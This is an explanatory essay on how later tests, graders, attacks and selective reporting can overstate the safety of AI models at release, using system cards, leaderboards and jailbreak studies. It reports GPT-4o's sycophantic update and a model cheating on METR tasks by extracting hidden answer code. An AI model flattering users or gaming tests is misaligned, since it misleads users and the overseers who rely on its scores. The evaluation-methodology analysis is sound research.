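# Hindsight Bias in AI Evaluation Suites and the Overstatement of Safety at Release

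## What a safety score at release claims, and how later information changes it

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was more predictable than it was. In AI evaluation, the term can also cover a related error. Someone scores an AI system's safety or capability using tests, answers, graders or attacks that did not exist when the developer released it, and readers take the score as a record of what the developer had shown by then. If the later score is more favorable, the release looks better supported than it was. Nobody appears to have measured the total size of this error in AI safety testing. The existing evidence covers only parts of it, and much of that evidence comes from other fields.

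### What developers test, and what they conclude

An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output, as described in engineering guidance from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A few lines of code can grade a question with one right answer. Safety tests more often need a person or another AI model to judge whether a reply was acceptable, such as a reply about the right dose of a drug. *Building strong safety evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), the source of that example, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. An evaluation suite is a set of such tests with their answer keys, graders and settings.

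Before a release, Anthropic runs safety evaluations, risk assessments and bias evaluations, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*. The safety evaluations cover topics such as child exploitation and self-harm, and include clear violations of the company's usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Anthropic's own models grade the replies, with some human review. According to Business Standard, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also combine automated tests with human work, including red-teaming, in which specialists try to break a model's safeguards. All of these test a model's outputs. *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes such tests from contextual ones, which examine how a model changes what people actually do.

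The results go into a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that the developer publishes at or near release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety when the model acts on its own with tools, and alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. The company says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evals someone built.

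Most problems arise in the step from score to claim. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats evaluations as laboratory experiments and asks what each one measured and what claims that supports. A model's ability to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, for example, is not direct evidence that it could help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment.

Dates complicate both of Batalis's questions, as the phrase "safer than its predecessor" shows. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company identifies a failure in a model, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and tracks the results across model generations. Suppose it finds a failure in model A some months after release, writes the test, and runs it on A and on the new model B. B's score is available at B's release, but nobody could have run the test when A came out.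 A will probably also do badly, because its own failure inspired the test. The scores are a sound comparison of the two models today, but very weak evidence of how safe A looked at its release.

Developers sometimes date their claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on coverage dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the coverage date as 15 July 2026 and remarks that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

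### Five dated components

A score depends on at least five things, and each of them has a date.

| Symbol | Component | What it covers | Example of a change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Model version | The model's weights (its learned numbers), standing instructions and safeguards | The developer adds a filter |
| T | Test items | The prompts or tasks, as a fixed set | Evaluators add prompts based on a recent incident |
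| K | Answer key | The record of which responses or outcomes count as correct or safe | Experts correct wrong answers |
| G | Grader | The person, program or model that turns a response into a score | A newer model takes over the grading |
| E | Elicitation | The prompts, tools and effort that bring out what a model can do, including attacks | Researchers publish a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets round safeguards |

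Write a score as S(M, T, K, G, E). Let d(x) be the date on which component x first became available in exactly the form used, and let R be the release date. Then:

- a *release-time score* is one for which M is the version that the developer released and all five dates fall on or before R;
- a *retrospective score* is one for which at least one of the five dates falls after R.

The symbols and the two terms are coined here and have no standing in the field.

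The date of the test does not determine whether a score is release-time or retrospective. A laboratory that had kept the original weights, prompts, answer key, grader and attack scripts could compute a release-time score two years after release, while an evaluator who tried a new jailbreak the morning after release would get a retrospective score.

The date of a test set is the date on which someone finalized which tests it includes, so a set of twenty tests published in 2024 but selected in 2026 dates from 2026.

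It can be hard to tell which model M refers to, because training produces many snapshots of a model and an outside evaluator may receive a different one from the one that is released. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Such a score can rest entirely on information from before the release and still not be a score of the released model.

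In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reads the Claude 4 system card as describing a process in which Anthropic runs the same evaluations on many snapshots and uses the results to steer training. nostalgebraist infers that the company stops when enough tests pass, though the card does not state this rule. If the inference is right, the released snapshot was certain to pass enough tests, so its score can be weak evidence of safety even if it involves no hindsight.

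Changes to the other components can change a score even when the model stays the same. Ryan, citing Anthropic's post, reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can depend on whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answer options. A model used as a grader may pass a reply that contains harmful information because the reply also contains a warning. Anthropic recommends checking such graders against human experts and documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. Anyone trying to date the components would need the same documentation.

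Later information can raise a score. If a developer releases a model and months later writes new standing instructions telling it to treat political viewpoints even-handedly, its even-handedness score can rise even though the weights haven't changed. Figures on Anthropic's Transparency Hub give a rough idea of how large such a rise might be. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% for even-handedness through the API and 95.7% in the claude.ai app, where the standing instructions ask for even-handed engagement. The figures compare two settings rather than two dates, and other differences between the settings may account for part of the gap. In guidance for people who build evaluations, Anthropic warns against testing through the API when the claim is about a consumer chatbot.

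Later information can also lower a score. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic first reported that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 86.81% of it correctly in a set-up with several cooperating agents. An improved checking process then flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions. Anthropic updated its list of blocked pages and reran those problems with the leaks removed, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. In a later version of the card, Anthropic lowered the figure to 86.57%, a change fully accounted for by the three lost answers out of 1,266 questions.

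That correction is tiny, and BrowseComp is a capability test. A higher score makes a model look safer on a test of refusals but less safe on a test of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. Later information can therefore overstate safety by raising or lowering a score, depending on what the test measures.

### Three questions about one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a model in March on 500 harmful requests, and the model refuses 480 of them, or 96%. A jailbreak published in January would have lowered the refusal rate to 85%, but the developer did not try it. In August, researchers publish a stronger jailbreak that lowers the March model's rate to 40%. In September, the developer blocks both jailbreaks, and the patched system refuses 99%.

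The developer measured a refusal rate of 96% at release, but could have measured 85% with the methods available then. People now know that the released model's refusal rate falls to 40% under a good attack. The September figure of 99% belongs to a different M. A reader who sets it beside the March release date overstates the safety of that release by 3 points against what the developer measured, 14 points against what it could have measured, and 59 points against what is now known.

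A critic who faults the March evaluators for overlooking the 40% makes the same error in the opposite direction, by treating a retrospective score as a release-time one. Criticizing them over the 85% would be fair. The 40% is the right number for someone deciding in October whether to keep using the March version. Retrospective scores are often the better guide to what a model is like, but they are not an accurate record of what was known at release.

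People disagree about how far apart the first two answers are in practice. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that, because of weak elicitation, companies report capabilities substantially, sometimes massively, below the true ones. If so, developers could have measured much more than they did. The essay acknowledges that companies hide most of their elicitation from outsiders, so its claim is more an informed judgement than a measurement.

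Sometimes no useful number answers the second question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, meaning that models already scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A more sensitive test written a year later could produce a useful score for Opus 4.6, but that score could not be used to judge the grounds on which Anthropic acted.

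The phrase "the means of the time" is also ambiguous, because a test can be available to one company and not to another. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) describes how, in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Some of those tests may well have existed when the models came out, but the company that developed the model had no access to them. Counting such a test as available at release is reasonable when asking what the field as a whole could have found out, but unfair when asking whether one company was careless. Anyone who computes a release-time score has to say which question they are asking.

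### Fischhoff's experiments on outcome knowledge

The idea has one source in psychology and one in economics. The psychological source is *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, in which Baruch Fischhoff reported three experiments in 1975 (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage had four possible outcomes. One group, chosen at random, read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups got a false report. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

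Readers who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. A false report also raised estimates. People told that the Gurkas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4% on average, up from 21.3% among those not told the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people assigned a higher probability to an outcome when told it had happened, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average.

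He also asked readers to rate the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. In one of the student groups, readers who were told no outcome gave the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a 4.28, compared with 5.78 from those told that the British had won and 4.11 from those told that the Gurkas had. Being told an outcome thus changed which facts seemed to matter. Something similar can plausibly happen when a person rereads a long system card after an accident and one test among dozens now seems to have been a warning.

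The second experiment tested whether people can set aside an outcome they know. Eighty students read passages that included outcomes and were told to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome still exceeded those of the uninformed readers in 13 of 16 cases, and by 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it, on average, than those who had not.

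*Hindsight Bias (2012)*, a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, though that number reflects interest in hindsight bias more than whether the effect is real. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. The 2021 attempt, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed.

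In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an event with its outcome in mind put it at 58.85%. When then asked for a judgement in foresight, the same people put it at 49.22%, close to foresight judgements in general. People may be better at setting an outcome aside when they give both answers in turn. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable it had been went down. The 1975 percentages are best read as results for particular students and passages, not as estimates for the people who review AI releases.

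Fischhoff wrote that when information is limited, some surprises and failures are inevitable, and that it is "unfair and self-defeating" to harshly criticize decision makers without admitting that the system they work in is fallible. This applies to the critic in the invented case above.

### The leading index and data vintages

The distortion in Fischhoff's experiments was in people's judgement, not in any calculation from later data. In the economic source, the result misleads because it uses later data, even though the analysts are careful and their arithmetic is correct.

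The US Commerce Department used to publish a composite index of leading indicators, which combined series such as building permits, new orders and share prices in the hope that the index would turn before the economy did. The department revised each month's provisional value as late figures came in. It also sometimes changed the components or their weights, partly because the old ones had given poor warning of a recession, and then recalculated the index for earlier years. An economist who tested the finished series on past recessions was therefore testing an index whose makers already knew about those recessions.

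In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the index without the benefit of later revisions. They assembled the index as it stood at each past date, used only data available at the time to forecast industrial production, and compared the results with forecasts from the revised index. The forecasts from the original data were substantially worse. Part of the predictive power that earlier studies had found in the index came from later revisions.

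Both ingredients have counterparts in AI testing. Revised figures resemble a corrected answer key (K), and components that the department chose after seeing which ones worked resemble a test set assembled after the results were in (T). But the leading index is an analogy, and it cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in a safety suite.

Economists call a dataset as it stood on a given date a *vintage*. The index value for a month in 1974 may differ between the vintage of the following month and a vintage from 1989, without either being a mistake. The later figure is usually the better estimate of what the economy was doing, but a forecaster at the time could have used only the earlier one. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps a public archive of vintages called ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data), where users can look up many economic series as they stood on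 a chosen past day.

System cards also go through small revisions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) opens with a dated changelog. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic replaced a chart of results on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, because the chart had shown scores on the public test set instead of the semi-private one. It also corrected a statement that it had trained only on the benchmark's public training set. It had actually trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets, though not on the semi-private set, which the reported scores came from. Someone who cites the card without a date could mean either version.

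### Names for the parts

No single name covers the whole subject, so readers have to search under several. In finance and forecasting, the usual term is *look-ahead bias*, which occurs when a test simulates a past date but uses information that did not exist then. Machine-learning researchers speak of *contamination*, or more loosely of leakage, when test items or their answers are in a model's training data. Economists distinguish real-time data from revised data. Statisticians call it selective reporting when researchers publish only the results that suit them. Presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first is called HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known". *Preregistration*, a public and dated plan that researchers file before they see the results, is meant to prevent both. Psychologists also study *outcome bias*, judging a decision by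 how it turned out, which is easy to confuse with hindsight bias. The two differ because a person can remember accurately how uncertain a release looked at the time and still condemn it because it ended badly.

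## Choosing the tests after seeing the results

A developer can raise a safety score without changing any of the model's answers by choosing which tests to report after seeing the results. This can happen without dishonesty. A team runs more tests than it can write up, tries several settings for each, and finds that some tests are broken and others are no longer informative. It reports the rest, and after an incident it adds a test for whatever went wrong. The people making these decisions usually know the scores, and the scores probably influence some of their choices.

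If the developer chooses the tests before release, the score is still a release-time score. The hindsight is about the model's own results, which the developer has seen in full and the reader has not.

Research on jailbreaks suggests how much choice evaluators have. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the usual test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Researchers often cut them further, to as few as 40, and many explain poorly or not at all which prompts they kept. Beyer and colleagues also ran one automated attack on a small open model from Meta in five set-ups that a careful researcher might use, with differences in, for example, prompt formatting and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Someone who tried all five and reported only the lowest rate would make the model look about 6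 points safer than the average of the five, without writing anything false.

Dropping saturated tests is often little cause for suspicion, because it can lower a model's average score. If a model refuses 99% of requests on ten old tests and 80% on ten newer ones, its average is 89.5%, and removing the old tests lowers it to 80%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, includes a jailbreak test on which 11 of 22 models refused every request. Such a test can't separate those 11 models, but it can still raise their averages. Dropping tests is a problem when a developer does it because the model did badly on them.

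Readers can seldom tell why a test is missing, even when the developer publishes other safety results. *Silent Updates* (2026), a review of nine AI providers, found that seven publish quantitative safety metrics and six compare safety across versions. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 100,000 results for 5,816 models, found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. If a developer leaves out a bad result, there will usually be no other source for it.

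### What picking the best tests adds

Suppose a developer runs twenty safety tests, and the model's true rate of safe replies is 90% on each. Each test has 225 prompts, so each measured score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the developer reports only the five highest scores, their average will be about 92.4%, although the model is no safer on those five tests than on the other fifteen.

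The figure comes from the normal distribution. Among twenty independent draws, the five highest lie on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard errors above the mean. The average of those is about 1.21, and 1.21 times 2 points is 2.4 points. Milder selection adds less:

| Scores the developer reports | Expected average |
|---|---|
| All twenty | 90.0% |
| Best fifteen | 90.8% |
| Best ten | 91.5% |
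| Best five | 92.4% |
| Best one | 93.7% |

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for this selection. The usual standard error for an average of five such tests is 0.9 points, so a typical 95% interval would run from about 90.7% to 94.2% and miss the true rate. The bias is larger with smaller tests: at 40 prompts each, a single test's standard error is 4.7 points, and picking the best five of twenty adds more than 5 points to the average.

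The example assumes that all the tests have the same true rate, that their errors are independent, and that the developer selects on the score alone. Real suites are unlikely to meet the first two assumptions. If the errors of each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the tests share prompts, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5) and falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. The shared error can still raise or lower all the scores together, but the developer can't exploit it by choosing among the tests.

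Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. If the true rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points and everything else stays the same, the best five tests average about 94.4%. Running those five on fresh prompts would lower the average only to about 93%, rather than to 90% as in the original example, because most of the gain comes from having picked easy tests. A replication would largely confirm the published number, even though that number is a worse guide to all twenty tests than the one in the original example.

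The same arithmetic applies when people pick the best of many models on one test. The top scorer tends to have been lucky as well as good, which statisticians call the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of tasks from each benchmark and ranked the models again on each sample. They then measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark, and scaled the excess to the full number of tasks. By this method, the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high.

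On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which they compared 173 models, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks of each benchmark and rescored them on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. These benchmarks all measure capability or response quality, but the statistics would be the same for refusal rates.

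### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Xu and colleagues could see every model on the board, but a reader sees less when a developer tries many versions in private and publishes only one. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model's rating is based on these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

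"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some providers could test several unreleased variants at once on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10. The blogger Simon Willison also noted that the Llama 4 model that ranked near the top was not the one Meta released to the public.

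How much the practice raised ratings is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the board, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The objection to the simulation seems right, because the result depends on the spread and nobody outside Meta knows how much its 27 variants differed.

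Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live board without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One got a rating of 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. That is true, but a provider can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, picking the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and picking the best of 27 adds about 21. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the board and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

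On a fixed set of questions, two identical models that give the same answers get the same score, so a developer gains nothing by trying both. In the Arena, different users judge each copy, so even identical copies can get different scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) analyzes fixed benchmarks on which the variants' scores are partly correlated. In its examples, 27 variants with correlated scores need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of related models, it was 0.90 across all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the average score that the leaderboard used, because most of the noise in that average came from a small benchmark. A safety suite that gives a short test the same weight as a long one would have the same weakness.

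New data collected after the choice corrects for luck. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 still lets every provider test multiple unreleased variants, but it marks the rating of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough votes have come in after release. These votes correct the winner's rating, but they don't show how many variants lost. Singh and colleagues wanted more, including permanent publication of every score.

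Arena ratings measure user preference, not safety. If nostalgebraist is right about how Anthropic chooses among snapshots, something similar may happen with safety scores, but nobody seems to have published a count of the snapshots or tests that safety teams try and then leave out.

### Safety tests that rise with capability

A developer can also choose flattering tests before seeing the new model's results on them, if it knows which safety tests more capable models tend to do well on. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for such tests. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings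 agreed.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

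For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The more capable chat models of 2024 generally looked safer on the benchmarks in the top half of the table and less safe on those in the bottom two rows. Sometimes the choice is between parts of a single benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that lack the information needed to answer them and another set that supplies it. The first set had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, and the second had one of 76.8%. The second set is included for comparison with the first, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other developers have used it as a safety metric.

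A test with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer people. But the correlation undermines a developer's claim to have made progress on safety in particular, because the score would probably have risen anyway with a bigger model. As in the example with tests of unequal difficulty, this kind of gain persists when the test is rerun, unlike a gain from a lucky draw.

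The percentages are now out of date. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45 for an original panel of 21 models and +0.07 for 19 newer ones. Tests may have started or stopped tracking capability since 2024.

### The missing test for sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it published a longer account on 2 May.

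According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests before release, including those of behaviour, generally had good results. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no test in the release process tracked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the new version because of the trial's positive signals, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model.

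If a later version of GPT-4o passes the new sycophancy test, that is encouraging for the later version, but it can't be used to judge the decision in April, which concerned a different model and was made before OpenAI added the test.

There are better grounds for judging that decision. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and nine months earlier Ren and colleagues had used a sycophancy test and found that more capable chat models did worse on it. That test checks whether a model repeats the answer a user prefers, which is narrower than the behaviour users met in April, so it might have missed the problem. Still, even without knowing how the launch turned out, a critic can reasonably ask why the release process included no sycophancy test.

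The testers' remarks are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, the remarks "were hinting at something important". But once Fischhoff's readers knew an outcome, they also rated the facts that fitted it as more relevant. It would help to know how often expert testers call a model slightly off before a launch that goes well, but OpenAI gives no figure.

### Deciding what counts as a success

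Even when the tests are fixed, someone has to decide how to score odd cases. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its revised task suite, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

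| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts by the same model. A low number is reassuring on a test of potentially dangerous capability, so a developer would choose the first row to play down risk or the last row to advertise its model's skill.

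Each rule has some merit. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems right because the model hasn't done the task, but it understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

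METR already had a standard rule, so readers can tell that it didn't choose 11.3 hours because the figure was low. Researchers who preregister tests for future models give readers the same assurance by publishing their scoring rules beforehand. METR also published the other two figures and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

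### When changing the suite is justified

Developers have a good defence for much of this. A suite that never changed would keep testing only for the dangers its makers had in mind when they wrote it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance, and only 34% state their blind spots. OpenAI conceded after the GPT-4o episode that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. A developer that found a new kind of failure and chose not to write a test for it would deserve more criticism than one that changed its suite.

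This defence works when the reason for changing the tests is independent of the scores the developer is about to publish, and when the claim is about the present. "Our current model passes the sycophancy test we added in May" is a good claim. The defence fails if the developer chooses its tests after seeing which ones the new model passes, or if it combines results from an old suite and a new one to show progress over time. Outsiders can check whether the developer chose tests this way only if it also lists the tests it ran and left out.

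Even tests added with good intentions can make the next model look safer than the old one when it isn't. In the earlier example of twenty tests, the developer might build its next suite from the five on which the old model did worst, because they look like weaknesses. The old model's recorded average on those five is about 87.6%. A new model that is exactly as safe will average 90% and seem to have improved by 2.4 points. If the developer runs the old model again on fresh prompts, its expected average is also 90%, and the apparent improvement disappears.

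## Retesting a released system after its safeguards and the known attacks have changed

A developer can retest an old model on new prompts only if it has kept that model. Retesting is harder for outsiders, because most of them reach a commercial model over the internet and get whatever the provider is running that day. The provider can change the weights, the standing instructions (the system prompt) or the filters without changing the model's name. Someone who tests a chatbot today and attributes the result to last year's release may therefore have tested a different system.

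New safeguards tend to raise a safety score, while new attacks and better elicitation tend to lower it even when the system hasn't changed. When these effects offset each other, a retest can produce a score close to the original by coincidence.

### What a model's name refers to

Developers often offer a model under both a dated name, which should always lead to the same snapshot, and an undated one, which leads to whichever snapshot they currently prefer. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the name gpt-3.5-turbo from a June 2023 snapshot to a January 2024 one, as Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness Over Time*. Two people who tested gpt-3.5-turbo a week apart that month could have tested different snapshots.

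A dated model name offers only limited protection against changes to the system. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update weights, safety policies and the infrastructure that runs the model without changing the address users call. *Agentic Security* (2026), which is about AI tools for authorized break-in tests, describes a project in which one component began, halfway through, to refuse work it had done the week before. The project's code was the same, but the provider had changed its safety classifier. Refusal tests run before and after that change could have made the model appear safer even if its weights were identical.

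To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). They sent each endpoint a tiny prompt and asked for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests and looks for shifts larger than the usual noise. In laboratory trials on small open models, it could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1 prices, it would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

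Chauvin and colleagues counted 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years at six of the ten providers, which ran 147 of the endpoints. The average was a little more than one change per endpoint per year, and rates ranged from 0.8 to 2.2 across providers. Some of these changes may have had no effect on safety, because new chips or software can trigger the method as easily as new weights can. The method also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the text of the replies.

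Chauvin and colleagues list new jailbreaks among the reasons for changing a model. This makes safety retests unusually hard to interpret, because providers may have written an update to stop the very attacks that are now in the suite. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), of the non-profit FAR.AI, adapted published attacks for *AI Security Leaderboard* instead of copying them, because they assumed that providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely.

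Changes can also make a system less safe. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A safety test run during one of these incidents would have been a poor guide to Grok's behavior a week earlier or later.

Some changes in the set-up may have little effect on a retest. For example, a system prompt can include the current date, which may differ from the date in the original test without anyone noticing. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested six models on 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. No plausible date made a statistically significant difference to how often a model wrongly refused. Implausible dates such as 1941 did, raising the share of prompts that one small Llama model refused from 6% to between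 18% and 22%.

### Better attacks on the same weights

Open-weight models make it easier to tell whether a score fell because the test got harder or the model got weaker, because anyone can download and keep the weights. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), published by the security company F5, ranks models each month by how well they resist attack. Three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models lost 11 to 18 points between two editions, with the largest fall from 91.03 to 73.31. If F5 used the same weights both times, the models themselves did not get weaker. New attacks are a likely explanation, though a different hosting set-up or grader could also have lowered the scores.

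A system may also do well on old attacks because they are old. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* describes a study of Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens prompts for attacks. The model caught about 91% of attacks on public benchmarks but only 33.8% of those that were new to it. F5's own researchers found a similar pattern in general-purpose models, which did substantially better on public attack sets than on new variations. F5 sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the finding, but Timm and colleagues expected the same pattern when they chose not to copy published prompts.

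Safeguards have improved as well. Xander Davies works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, he reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers eventually broke every system. Attackers also got better over that period, so those times may understate how much the safeguards improved. The later methods might have broken the older models in less than 10 minutes.

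Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem with elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one of its suites of hacking exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that this limit makes results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 100% success rate on five of the suite's six longest tasks. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. An evaluator who retests the same weights without the limit a year from now will measure greater capability than the original test did.

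### An invented example with two versions and two suites

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January and reports that 92% of its replies to a suite of attacks were safe. By October, researchers have published new attacks, an evaluator has built a new suite from them, and the developer has updated the model and its filters.

| Safe replies | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | 92% | 71% |
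| Current version | 97% | 90% |

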